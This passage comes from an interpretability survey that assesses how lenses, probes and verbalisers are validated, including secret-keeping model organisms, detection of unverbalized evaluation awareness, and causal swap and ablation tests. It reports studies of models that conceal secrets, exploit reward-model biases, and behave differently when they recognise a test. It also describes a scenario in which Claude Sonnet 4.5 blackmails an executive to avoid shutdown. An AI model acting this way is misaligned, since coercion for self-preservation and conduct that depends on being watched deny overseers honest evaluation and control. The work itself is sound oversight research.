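Success at any layer also counts, which gives a lens many attempts. Gurnee and colleagues report results at 25 layers, so at $k = 10$ a lens could show up to 250 different words and need only one of them to be right. Choosing 250 words at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would include the right one only 0.25% of the time, but a lens has better odds because its words tend to be related to the question. On a question about the solar system, it might list several planets. A lens whose readings change from layer to layer also gets more attempts than one that settles on the answer early, as the tuned lens tends to.

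A stricter test would require the intermediate to appear before the answer, or several intermediates to appear in the right order. Some of the arithmetic results for Sonnet 4.5 pass this test. Different partial results were readable in different bands of layers, in the order the calculation would require them. Nanda finds this persuasive, but notes that the graph shows only a sample of the layers and may make the bands look more separate than they are.

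Pass@k also doesn't penalize false positives. Suppose a lens lists *Mars* among its top ten tokens on every question about colour, including those unrelated to planets. It gets full credit on the prompt where *Mars* is the right intermediate and loses nothing on the rest. Two lenses with the same pass@k could therefore differ greatly in how often the concepts they display are actually present. Someone using a lens to look for a hidden goal doesn't know the answer beforehand, so they need to know how far to trust the words it displays. Nanda would like to see data on the J-lens's false positives, and expects the lens to be more useful for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them.

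The restriction to single-token words leaves out the concepts that a vocabulary lens handles badly. Barez and colleagues point out that if a lens returns "photo", a reader can't tell whether it stands for photoperiodism or another word. A score computed on *Mars* and *nine* doesn't show how the lens would do on photoperiodism. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) addresses this limitation.

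Models also differ in which concepts have their own token. Qwen's vocabulary includes Chinese tokens for whole phrases, and Nanda's team noticed that tokens meaning "what does it mean" appeared in the J-lens on ambiguous sentences, such as a line of verse that at first looks like prose. Shortly afterwards, "song" or "poem" appeared. If an English-based model does something similar, a lens with one direction per token cannot show it.

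Gurnee and colleagues chose the prompts, the intermediates and the token positions themselves, and they compared variants of the J-lens on the same six sets. The default version did slightly better than the alternatives at finding intermediates, so tuning to the test may have raised its score a little. This probably doesn't account for its lead, because the variants differed little. The choice of prompts is a bigger concern, because someone who has worked with a lens for months will tend to think of examples on which it does well, even without meaning to.

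There is little outside evidence on this so far. Besides Nanda's replication, Yan and colleagues reused the six tasks on Qwen3-8B, but they compared only versions of the J-lens. They also changed the measure, counting every combination of layer and position at which an intermediate is in the top ten. The original J-lens averaged about 40 combinations on the multilingual prompts and fewer than 5 on the association prompts. Their version, which keeps only the largest derivatives, scored higher on five of the tasks and slightly lower on multihop. A lens scores higher on their measure if it shows a concept at more layers and positions, whereas one appearance is enough for pass@k, so the two measures could rank the same lenses differently.

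### Transformers compiled from programs

When a model is compiled from a known program, researchers know in advance what its middle layers compute. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that translates short programs into transformer weights. One program calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". In the compiled model, a perceptron layer writes 1 if the current token is "x" and 0 otherwise, and the attention layer after it averages these values. The compiler gives each variable its own part of the residual stream, at right angles to all the others, so researchers also know where to look for it.

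Unlike Tracr's networks, trained networks usually represent more concepts than they have dimensions, so the concepts overlap, and they also include normalisation steps. *InterpBench* (2024) offers somewhat more realistic models. It consists of 85 small transformers trained to carry out the same computations as compiled ones, plus one trained to follow a simplified version of a circuit that researchers had proposed for GPT-2. They were trained until transplanting an internal variable from one input to another always changed the output as the program predicts, and transplanting anything else never changed it.

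These models have a more basic drawback for testing lenses. A lens outputs tokens from the model's vocabulary, and no token in a compiled model's vocabulary means "the current token is x". One can test whether a probe recovers that variable, but there is no correct token for a lens to output.

### Models that keep a secret

A full-sized language model can learn a secret that has a name. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of *model organism*, which are models with a known hidden property that researchers use to test detection methods. The first kind gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never says it. The second follows instructions encoded in Base64 but doesn't reveal them. The third answers questions as if the user were a woman, or a man, but denies knowing the user's gender.

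To test a method, they gave its output and one conversation to a smaller language model, the auditor, which had to guess the secret. On ordinary prompts, the top tokens from the logit lens improved the auditor's guesses in most settings. The output of sparse autoencoders, networks that split an activation into many features of which only a few are active at once, did too.

They then extracted the same kind of information from the original model, before it had learned any secret. This didn't help the auditor and sometimes misled it, so the improvement came from what the model had learned rather than from clues in the conversation. The encoded instructions were a partial exception, because the original model could already decode some of them.

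When the prompts asked for the secret outright, the lens did less well, and in the secret-word setting no method helped much. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse such a question without representing the secret internally, so the activations contained it in only some runs. The researchers know what the model has learned but not whether a particular hidden state contains it, so when a lens finds nothing, they can't tell whether it missed the secret or the secret was absent.

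The auditor's success also measures usefulness more than accuracy, because a weak auditor can fail to use a correct reading and a good one can guess the word from the hints. In two of the three settings, the most effective method needed no access to the model's internals. It started the model's reply with words such as "My secret is:" and let the model continue, and the auditor then found the secret over 90% of the time.

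### A marker for evaluation awareness

Unlike these secrets, which are the same in every conversation, evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is being tested) varies from prompt to prompt. Safety researchers care about it because a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. They usually measure it by having another model search the written reasoning for remarks about tests, which misses any awareness that isn't written down.

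Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite results in which Claude Opus 4.6 identified test situations more often than Opus 4.5 when asked afterwards (45.5% versus 12.5%), but brought up the subject unprompted less often (2.3% versus 11.0%).

To get a label for each prompt, they trained Qwen3.5-27B to print a marker, the section sign §, in its answer whenever it believes it is in an evaluation. They first fine-tuned it on 164,470 invented documents describing a fictional series of models, the X100, whose members follow this rule. The model then used the marker but also reasoned at length about whether it was in a test. They had another model cut those passages from the reasoning, then trained Qwen to prefer the edited versions. Afterwards, its reasoning hardly ever mentioned evaluation, except on general ability benchmarks,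 where up to 20% of the reasoning still included a remark that a question looked like a test item.

They then tried to predict the marker from the model's activations before it appeared, using three families of methods:

- Ten linear probes. Four are mean-difference probes, directions found by subtracting average activations on deployment prompts from those on evaluation prompts. The other six learned from reasoning in which the original Qwen had mentioned a test.
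- 22 J-lens readouts, which add up the probability that the lens gives to lists of words about evaluation or deployment, in some cases after subtracting the probability of control words.
- Activation Oracles, which received an activation and had to say whether the model believed it was in evaluation or in deployment.

They built all of these on the original Qwen, so none could have learned what the marker means. The table gives the AUC (called AUROC above; 0.5 is equivalent to guessing) for the best version of each, read just before the model starts to reason.

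| Benchmark | Best probe | Best J-lens readout | Best Activation Oracle readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real users' conversations) | 0.794 | 0.821 | 0.562 |
| BBH (reasoning puzzles) | 0.850 | 0.777 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench (harmful requests with added signs of a test) | 0.512 | 0.657 | 0.702 |
| Triggers (harmful tasks edited to hint at a test) | 0.527 | 0.516 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.661 | 0.717 | 0.632 |

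The J-lens did fairly well on WildChat, but no method did well everywhere, and on Triggers none was distinguishable from guessing. The medians are also somewhat inflated, because each column shows the best of many candidates. The J-lens result depended heavily on the list of words, and a readout taken from Anthropic's work had a median of only 0.531 at the same position. For the oracle, Donnelly and colleagues checked how much the selection mattered by asking the same questions of the original Qwen, which had no oracle training. The best of its 18 readouts reached 0.580, so the training added little.

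The BBH figures are of little use because every prompt in that benchmark opens with "Answer" or "Make", and this word alone predicts the marker with an AUC of 0.973. A method that could only tell the two prompt formats apart would therefore appear to detect evaluation awareness very well. Without BBH, the medians fall to 0.527 for the probe, 0.657 for the J-lens and 0.562 for the oracle.

### What the marker measures

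Donnelly and colleagues conclude that current methods are not yet reliable detectors of unstated evaluation awareness. This conclusion depends on the marker being a good label for evaluation awareness, so the criterion problem arises here too.

The best evidence for the marker comes from changing what the model believes about its situation. When the system prompt stated that the model was under evaluation, the marker rate on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, rose from 5.0% to 94.3%. When the prompt stated that this was not an evaluation, the rate fell below 1% on every benchmark tested with that prompt. Borsboom and colleagues' causal account requires this kind of evidence. But it mainly shows that the model applies the rule when told whether it is being evaluated, whereas the cases of interest are those in which it has to recognise a test by itself.

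For those cases, Donnelly and colleagues compared the marker with what the original Qwen wrote in its reasoning on the same 3,176 prompts. The correlation was 0.26 (Kendall's $\tau_b$, which equals the ordinary correlation for two yes-or-no labels). The correlation was 0.42 for remarks that a question looked like a test item, and −0.09 for remarks that the user's purpose was to test the model. The marker therefore mostly tracks whether a question looks like a test item. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the model printed it 99.7% of the time.

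EvalAwareBench and Triggers consist of harmful requests, where suspicion about the user's purpose is common. On Triggers, that suspicion appeared in 27% of the original Qwen's reasoning, but the trained model printed the marker on only 4.8% of the prompts. If the trained model still represents the suspicion but doesn't print the marker for it, a probe or lens that correctly detects it is counted as wrong. Some of the failure on these two benchmarks in the table could therefore come from the label.

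The training may have contributed to this. Donnelly and colleagues kept responses to benchmark questions only if they contained the marker, and responses to WildChat only if they didn't. Half of the preference pairs then penalised the model for leaving out the marker on a benchmark question or printing it in a WildChat conversation. The model could have done much of this by learning what benchmark questions look like. The source of a prompt may therefore have contaminated the label, much as teachers' ratings contaminated an intelligence test with good behaviour in Cronbach and Meehl's example.

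Treating the original Qwen's remarks as the true standard instead would be a mistake. Models don't write down everything they notice, which is the reason for the experiment, and training has since changed the model. A correlation of 0.26 shows that the two labels differ, but not which one better measures evaluation awareness.

The marker is also a token the model prints, so the methods in the table are again predicting an output. It is still a better criterion for a lens than agreement with the next token, because nobody fitted the lens to it and it comes much later in the response. But the label would be wrong if the model recognised a test and didn't print the marker, or printed it without recognising a test.

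### From built models to ordinary ones

Good results on a model organism may overstate how well a lens works, because they can depend on the organism's training data. In an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained the secret-word and gender models without any unrelated conversations. This biased the activations towards the secret and made the lens and similar methods unrealistically effective on the secret word. They later mixed in ten times as much unrelated chat, and in that version no method did well when prompts asked for the word directly.

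Nanda has a similar reservation about one of Anthropic's tests, in which the J-lens returned *reward* and *bias* on a model trained to exploit the biases of the systems that scored it. Nanda was very impressed, because many researchers had taken a while to find that behaviour, but suspects that such training can make a model represent the narrow subject of its fine-tuning all the time. A goal that an ordinary model learns gradually over several stages of training may also be more spread out in its activations, as Cywiński and colleagues acknowledge secrets may be.

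Bad results are also hard to generalize. Donnelly and colleagues consider their setting easy in several respects, partly because the model relies on conspicuous cues, so probes that fail here would plausibly do no better on subtler cases. This inference is less certain for the J-lens, which reads what a state disposes the model to say, because this model had been trained not to say anything about evaluation. The training may have weakened the signal that the lens picks up. Something similar seems to have happened with the secret-word models, where training strongly suppressed the English token for the word, and getting the model to reveal the word in another language worked better. A model that has no occasion to mention a test might be easier for the lens to read.

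Donnelly and colleagues could test this with a model they already have, the version from before they trained it not to discuss evaluation. That version's reasoning usually discusses evaluation openly, but they could compare the two versions just before the reasoning starts, where the readings were strongest. If the J-lens predicted the marker much better in the earlier version, the training would be a likely reason for the lens's poor results.

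## Checking whether the model uses what the lens reports

Even if a lens correctly reports that a state carries the concept *spider*, the model may have arrived at "8" without using that concept. To test this, researchers change the concept inside the model and see whether the answer changes with it.

### How a concept can be readable but unused

Later layers respond strongly to some directions in a hidden state and hardly at all to others, but a decoder can read any of them. The two small models in the earlier worked example differ in this way. One computes its score for "8" as $sq$ and the other as $q$ alone, where $s$ represents a spider and $q$ a question about legs. On the web-spinning prompt, $s$ and $q$ are both 1, and a decoder can read the spider equally well in both models. Setting $s$ to 0 lowers the score for "8" to 0 in the first model but leaves it at 1 in the second.

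Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort such claims using Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions. The questions are whether A goes with B, which observation can answer; whether changing A changes B, which takes an intervention to answer; and whether changing A would have changed B on one particular input. If a probe can predict from a layer's activations whether a model will refuse a request, refusal is decodable from that layer, but the layer doesn't necessarily compute it. If editing the layer changes how often the model refuses, the layer has a causal effect on refusal for the prompts tested. Other mechanisms may also affect refusal, and this one may not matter on new kinds of attack.

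A researcher can test a swap on a single prompt by rerunning the prompt with the edit and reading the new answer. Joshi and colleagues think that claims about particular inputs are largely unverifiable without controlled supervision, which seems too pessimistic for this case. It is harder to tell whether the edit only replaced *spider* with *ant* or changed something else as well.

### Ablation and the lens-coordinate swap

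*Ablation* removes a direction from the hidden state. If $v$ is the lens vector for *spider*, the edited state is

$$h' = h - \frac{v \cdot h}{v \cdot v}\,v$$

The remaining layers then run on $h'$, and the KL divergence between the original and new outputs measures how much the removed component mattered. *Mean ablation* instead sets the component to its average over many texts, since zero may be an unusual value for it.

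Ablation predicts that the answer will suffer but not what will replace it. A *lens-coordinate swap* makes a more specific prediction. On the web-spinning prompt, it goes as follows:

1. Run the prompt and check that *spider* appears in the lens at middle layers.
2. Take the lens vectors $v_s$ for *spider* and $v_a$ for *ant*, and work out how much of each the state contains. Call these amounts $c_s$ and $c_a$.
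3. Exchange the two amounts and leave the rest of the state alone.
4. Do this at every token position over a band of layers, and let the model finish.
5. See whether the top answer is now the number of legs on an ant.

With the two vectors as the columns of a matrix $V$, the amounts are $c = V^{\dagger}h$, where $V^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$. The pseudoinverse is needed because lens vectors overlap, so a simple dot product with $v_s$ would also count some of the *ant*. Multiplying out the exchange gives

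$$h' = h + (c_s - c_a)(v_a - v_s)$$

For example, let $v_s = (1, 0, 0)$, $v_a = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and $h = (3.6, 0.8, 5)$. The state $h$ contains 3 units of *spider*, 1 unit of *ant* and an unrelated component in the third coordinate. After the swap it is $(2.8, 2.4, 5)$, with 1 unit of *spider*, 3 units of *ant* and the third coordinate unchanged.

In Claude Sonnet 4.5, this procedure changed the top answer from "8" to "6". The edit didn't add a 6 to the state, so the later layers presumably supplied the ant's leg count. The swap does almost nothing if the state already contains about as much *ant* as *spider*, because $c_s - c_a$ is then close to zero.

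### The causal tests of the 2023 tuned lens paper

Belrose and colleagues had already tested the tuned lens causally in 2023. They first asked whether the directions that matter most to the lens also matter to the model. They defined the influence of a direction $v$ on a function $f$ as

$$\sigma(v; f) = \mathbb{E}_h\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(h)\,\|\,f(r(h, v))\big)\big]$$

where $r(h, v)$ is the state after mean ablation of $v$. With the lens as $f$, they searched for the direction with the greatest influence, then for the most influential direction at right angles to it, and so on. They call this *causal basis extraction*. Then they ablated each direction in the model itself and measured the change in its output.

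This test produced the 0.89 rank correlation mentioned earlier for Pythia 410M. No direction had a large influence on the lens and a small one on the model. The model was somewhat more sensitive than the lens, and even the least influential directions changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits.

In their second test, they checked whether editing the state changes the lens's output and the model's output in the same way. At each layer of Pythia 160M, they took the ten most influential directions and replaced the state's components along them with those from another, randomly chosen text. This method, *resampling ablation*, should keep the edited state fairly natural because the model itself produced the inserted values. They then compared the change in the lens's probabilities with the change in the model's, using a kind of cosine similarity. The two changes were more alike in later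 layers, and at every layer they were somewhat more alike for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

These tests are better evidence than a low KL divergence, because a lens could predict the output well from features the model never uses. But they still compare the lens with the output, and a lens that skips ahead could pass both. In the worked example, setting $s$ to 0 can lower the fitted lens's reading of "8" along with the first model's own score. Testing the label requires editing a named concept and predicting the answer that should follow.

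### Swapping named concepts

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues ran such swaps on 50 factual prompts that each require one unstated step. They chose the replacement at random from the same category as the true intermediate, and counted a swap as successful only if the model's top prediction became the answer that fit the replacement. J-lens swaps succeeded on 54% of trials in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps along logit-lens and tuned-lens directions succeeded substantially less often in all three models.

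Ablation also favoured the J-lens. On the multihop prompts, removing the J-lens direction for the intermediate concept changed the output, measured by KL divergence, about twice as much as removing either of the other lenses' directions. This result is the weaker of the two because KL divergence counts any change in the output, including changes unrelated to the concept.

Some swaps tested longer computations. Sonnet 4.5 had to work out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, which goes through 21 and 42 to 49. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced 42 with 63, the top answer became 70, which is 63 + 7. When they replaced 21 with 63, it became 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. The effect of the vector for 63 depended on which intermediate value it replaced, so it wasn't simply pushing the model towards one output.

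A swap could also succeed because the swapped vectors partly encode the answer. If the vector for *spider* overlaps with the vector for *8*, and *ant* with *6*, then exchanging the animals (the intermediates) also partly exchanges the numbers (the answers). In that case, the swap should start to work at the same depth as a direct swap of the answers. Gurnee and colleagues applied both kinds of swap over different ranges of layers and found that the intermediate swap took effect a median of about 17% earlier. This is good evidence against this explanation in Sonnet 4.5, but it needs checking again for each model. On some prompts in the replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, changing the intermediate worked no better than changing the answer.

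They also tested the J-lens against directions found without it. For each intermediate concept in 90 two-hop prompts, they averaged the model's states over other prompts that implied the concept through different clues, then subtracted the average over all the intermediate concepts. They split the resulting mean-difference probe into a combination of 25 J-lens vectors and a remainder. The combination explained roughly 10–15% of the probe's variance.

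| What they swapped | Answer followed the swap |
|---|---|
| The J-lens vectors themselves | 60% |
| The part of the probe inside the J-lens directions | 61% |
| The remainder of the probe | 28% |
| The remainder, with the concept's J-lens components held at their original values | 6% |

So a small part of the concept's representation has most of the effect on the answer, and the rest works mainly by changing that part in later layers. The last row probably overstates this a little, because holding the J-lens components at their original values also keeps the original concept in place, which competes with the remainder.

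If a direction stands for France, the same edit should work for many different questions. Swapping *France* for *China* did change the capital, the language and the continent that the model gave, so the direction is hard to interpret as anything but a country. A single swap from *spider* to *ant* leaves narrower interpretations open, because the directions could stand for "eight-legged" and "six-legged" rather than the animals.

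Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, however, only 76 of 192 swaps succeeded. Country swaps succeeded most often, in 42 of 48 cases, while all 48 number-word swaps failed. Swaps tended to fail when the original concept was only weakly present in the lens before the edit, as expected from the swap formula. Doubling the strength of the edit raised the number of successes to 101. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the number-word swaps failed because the model may compute with small numbers outside the J-lens directions, or may represent them along directions that the J-lens vectors don't match. A failed swap is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use a concept.

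### A word that only some tasks depend on

The experiment that most clearly separates the presence of information from its use involves passages whose language is obvious but never named. Gurnee and colleagues used eight passages and four kinds of task: naming the language, answering a question that depends on it (flexible inference), continuing the text, and spotting an anomaly. The results for one Spanish passage are below, with three forms of the flexible inference task.

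| Task | Original answer | After swapping *Spanish* for *French* |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Does the passage switch languages partway? | Yes | Yes |

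The last question used the Spanish text with a French sentence inserted. The model still noticed that sentence after the swap, even though the lens components for the surrounding language then also stood for French. Across all eight passages, answers to the first two kinds of task followed the swap on essentially every trial, while answers to the other two hardly changed. Yet the language's name appeared in the J-lens at similar rates in all four kinds of task.

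The readouts alone give no reason to treat the four tasks differently. The lens was correct in all of them, since the model did have the information that the text was Spanish. But showing that the model has this information doesn't show that the model uses it, and a claim that it does has to specify the task.

The model didn't need the named concept *Spanish* at the edited positions to continue the passage. It may still have needed knowledge of the language, because the swap covered only the question's tokens. The passage remained in Spanish, so the model could still copy its vocabulary and grammar.

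The experiment on line breaks is less informative. Gurnee and colleagues changed every count in the forties to one in the sixties, and the model still broke its lines in the same place. But the lens had shown no numbers during that task, so the swap had little to exchange. When the model had to state the count, the same edit changed its answer from 46 to 65.

A model's use of a concept can also depend on the layer. In another experiment, a sentence about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower implied France, and the model was instructed to name either that country or a different one. After *France* was ablated in the earlier part of the range where the J-lens gives meaningful readings, the model could still name it. But when the model was supposed to name a different country, the same ablation made it about five times as likely to say "France". An equally large edit to another country's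 direction had a significantly smaller effect. Ablating *France* near the end of the network made the model less likely to say it under either instruction. A researcher who had tested only naming at the earlier layers would have concluded that the model wasn't using the concept.

### Decodability and causal effect in other methods

Probes can also decode information without identifying the features a model uses. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while it followed an instruction to answer true-or-false questions incorrectly. A linear probe on its hidden states separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.98. They then used a sparse autoencoder to split the states into 16,384 features, which they ranked once by how closely each aligned with the probe and once by how sensitive the model's choice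 between "True" and "False" was to small changes in it. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

They then removed features in groups of 16.

| Features removed | Answers that flipped | Relative shift in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| High on both lists | 12.1% | 0.049 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.164 |
| Most sensitive by gradient | 5.4% | 0.055 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

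The features most aligned with the probe changed its reading over three times as much as the shared features did, but flipped only half as many answers. Removing 54 shared features raised the share of flipped answers to 27%. Features chosen for sensitivity alone flipped no more answers than the probe-aligned features, so the use of sensitivity as one criterion for choosing the shared features does not by itself explain their larger effect.

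Removing the probe's entire direction did affect the model, flipping 18.1% of its answers. The direction seems to mix components that the model uses with others that mainly affect the probe, and a lens vector could easily be a similar mixture. It's unclear how far this generalises, because Tiwari and colleagues mainly studied one model, one layer and one task. Removing the shared features didn't make the model honest. Of 90 flipped answers in one test, 86 went from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%.

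*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) used a tiny artificial network in which the direction of every feature was known. A sparse autoencoder counts as having recovered a feature if one of its directions points almost the same way as the feature's. Ablation had no effect for 17 of the 22 matched directions in a poorly trained autoencoder and 2 of 22 in a well-trained one, because those directions never became active when the feature was present.

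Some of these inactive directions could still steer the network. The network sometimes stored two features on the same line, pointing opposite ways. The autoencoder's direction became active for only one of them, but pushing the state backwards along it reliably produced the other. Being able to write a concept along a direction therefore doesn't prove that the direction is active when the network runs normally.

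The spider swap both removes *spider* and adds *ant*. An answer of "6" mainly shows that the later layers respond to the lens's direction for *ant*. Ablating *spider* alone tests more directly whether the model had relied on *spider* there. Ideally, evidence that the model uses what the lens reports should include both swap and ablation results on the same prompts.

### Interventions as a criterion

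Interventions are the closest thing this field has to a ground truth for use, but they introduce their own errors. For example, an inaccurate direction distorts an intervention more than it distorts a readout. Suppose the model stores *spider* along a direction that has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the lens's vector. The lens's score for *spider* is only a fifth lower than it would be if the two matched exactly, so the word probably still ranks high. But ablating the lens's vector leaves $1 - 0.8^2$, or 36%, of the concept in place along its true direction, and the model may still answer "8". A stronger edit can compensate, but it also strengthens the part of the edit that points the wrong way.

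Edited states may also be unlike any that occur in practice. After the swap, the lens directions stand for an ant while most of the rest of the state still reflects a spider, a combination that ordinary text would probably never produce. The answer "6" shows how the later layers resolve this conflict, but they may work differently when there is none.

Tiwari and colleagues checked for damage by confirming that the model still answered "True" or "False" after every edit. This rules out gibberish, but a broken model that always said "False" would also pass. Their comparison of sizes is more convincing. Editing the features most aligned with the probe flipped fewer answers than editing the shared features, even though the probe-aligned features made up more of the state's length (13.9% versus 5.7%).

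Selective effects also suggest that an intervention hasn't simply damaged the model in general. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-lens directions at every position, except those for words the model was about to say. In the heaviest version, accuracy on two-hop questions fell to almost zero, but sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions were essentially unaffected. General damage should have harmed those tasks too, unless they are easier to do with a damaged state.

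Pushing a token may also just make the model say it. When Sonnet 4.5 had silently chosen a sport, swapping *Soccer* for *Rugby* made it report "Rugby". Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they would expect some link between the J-lens and the model's reports because of how they built the lens. The spider swap is better evidence because the model's answer differs from the word they inserted.

Their blackmail experiment is harder to interpret. In a test scenario where Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down, they ablated the J-lens directions for words such as *fake*, *fictional* and *simulation*. The share of responses whose written reasoning called the scenario a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from none in 180 to 13. They conclude that recognising the test contributed to the good behaviour. But they ablated the directions at every token position,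 so the ablation may have worked by keeping those words out of the written reasoning, which the model read when deciding what to do. Editing only the states before the reasoning begins would help to separate the effect of unstated recognition from the effect of the written reasoning.

The J-lens has a built-in advantage in all of these tests. Its matrix consists of average effects on the model's final state, so it favours directions that later layers respond to. Judging it by the effects of interventions is therefore somewhat circular, like judging the tuned lens by KL divergence. It is not fully circular, because the vector for *spider* comes from effects on saying "spider", while the swap test measures changes in the number of legs the model gives.

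A lens built without derivatives can also do well at swaps. Gurnee and colleagues made a *template lens*, which represents a word by the model's average state just before that word would come next, corrected for how states vary in general. On single-token concepts, its swaps worked about as well as the J-lens's. But as with the tuned lens, its readings sometimes skipped ahead to the answer in early layers. Successful swaps therefore don't validate everything a lens displays, because a lens whose directions control the model's answer can still give misleading readings.

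A better check compares the lens's readings with edits made without the lens. Gurnee and colleagues did this for the arithmetic prompt in Opus 4.5. To change 21 to another value, they averaged the model's states over many prompts for each intermediate result and added the difference between two averages at a single layer. The edit changed the answer only at around 71% of the network's depth for 21, around 79% for 42, and in the last few layers for 49. The J-lens had shown the three numbers rising to the top of its list at the same depths. Because the edits didn't use the lens's directions, the way they were built didn't guarantee this match. The check covers only one arithmetic prompt, and repeating it for *spider* would take many prompts that lead to a spider without naming one.

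## Ruling out readings that do not come from the model's state

Anyone who reads "the animal that spins webs" can guess *spider* without looking inside a model. A decoder that returns *spider* may have recovered the prompt from the hidden state and inferred the answer from it. Or it may return *spider* for many unrelated prompts. Discriminant evidence has to rule out explanations like these, and each needs its own control.

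| Possible source of a good-looking reading | Control |
|---|---|
| The decoder can learn to fit anything | Train it on random labels |
| The input text gives the answer away | Ask a model that sees only the text |
| The decoder already knows the answer | Use a target model and a decoder that know different things |
| Even an untrained network has the structure | Repeat the analysis on randomised copies of the network |
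| The decoder favours certain words | Count how often they appear where they shouldn't |

### Random labels and selectivity

Probes learn from labelled examples, so a powerful probe may learn the task itself and reveal little about the model's state. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measured this risk by comparing two tasks on the hidden states of ELMo, a language model from 2018. The real task was to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. The *control task* gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same in every sentence, so "dog" might always have label 12. Nothing in ELMo's training would lead it to represent these labels, so a probe can only get them right by recognising the word and memorising its label.

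*Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Perceptron, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Perceptron, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes were about equally accurate on the real labels, but the large perceptron did almost as well on random ones, so its 97.3% is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity also changed the comparison between ELMo's layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may have been more accurate on the first layer because that layer makes individual words easier to identify.

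If so, accuracy on random labels depends on the state as well as on the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects to control tasks on these grounds. Its prompting-based probe scored 74.48% on random labels, only about 20 points below its score on real ones. By that measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, but it ranked as the most selective in the paper's other tests. Low selectivity is therefore a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't prove that a probe's accuracy came entirely from the probe itself.

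Control labels can also test for a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether transplanting a state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers did better with the real labels, by an average AUROC of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

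The logit lens and the Jacobian lens don't learn from labels, so they can't memorise random ones. But researchers still choose a layer, a token position and a list of words, and with enough options some combination will fit the labels by chance. Donnelly and colleagues, for instance, compared 22 Jacobian lens readouts for detecting evaluation awareness. Repeating the whole selection with shuffled labels would show how well the best of 22 readouts scores when the labels carry no information.

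### What the text alone gives away

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested whether verbalisers need the activations at all. They call information *privileged* if it can be obtained from a model's internal states but not by prompting the model. They gave Patchscopes and a verbaliser trained on the LatentQA data six sets of factual questions from earlier verbaliser evaluations, such as questions about the currency of a country mentioned in a text. Each method read the activations of a copy of the same model. The baseline was that same model, given the original text and the question but no activations.

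The table shows accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B, with the average for a second open model, Ministral 8B, in the last row.

| Question | Text only | Trained verbaliser | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A country's currency | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.31 |
| The country a food comes from | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| An athlete's position | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| An athlete's sport | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| The company behind a product | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
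| A star's constellation | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Average, Llama | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| Average, Ministral | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.27 |

On Llama, the trained verbaliser did significantly better than the baseline on the two questions about athletes. This may be partly because an answer counted only if it appeared within the first 20 tokens, and models without verbaliser training tend to give longer replies.

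The Patchscopes scores are less reliable than they look. Li and colleagues first ran the method on several processors in parallel, and when they reran it sequentially, the Llama average rose from 0.38 to 0.49. Patchscopes also had an easier scoring rule, because it produced one output for each layer it pasted the state into, and only one of them had to be correct.

The trained verbaliser must have used the activations, since it had no other information about which country or athlete the text was about. But it could have supplied the currency or the sport from its own knowledge, so these questions can't show whether the target model had retrieved the fact.

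A verbaliser that scores the same as a text-only reader may still have read the state correctly. The target model computes its hidden state from the text with fixed weights, so a reader with the same weights can compute the same state. The baseline therefore tests whether the readout adds anything to the text, not whether it describes the state accurately.

The same limitation applies to prompts with a known intermediate step, since a good text-only reader could also work out *Mars* or *spider*. This mainly matters for verbalisers, because a single-matrix lens has little capacity to do the same.

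### Recovering the prompt from the activations

Li and colleagues checked whether the activations contain enough information for a verbaliser to reconstruct the input text and answer from that. They trained a separate Llama model on 8.8 million passages from a web-search dataset to reproduce the input from the layer 15 states, then tested it on the texts behind the factual questions.

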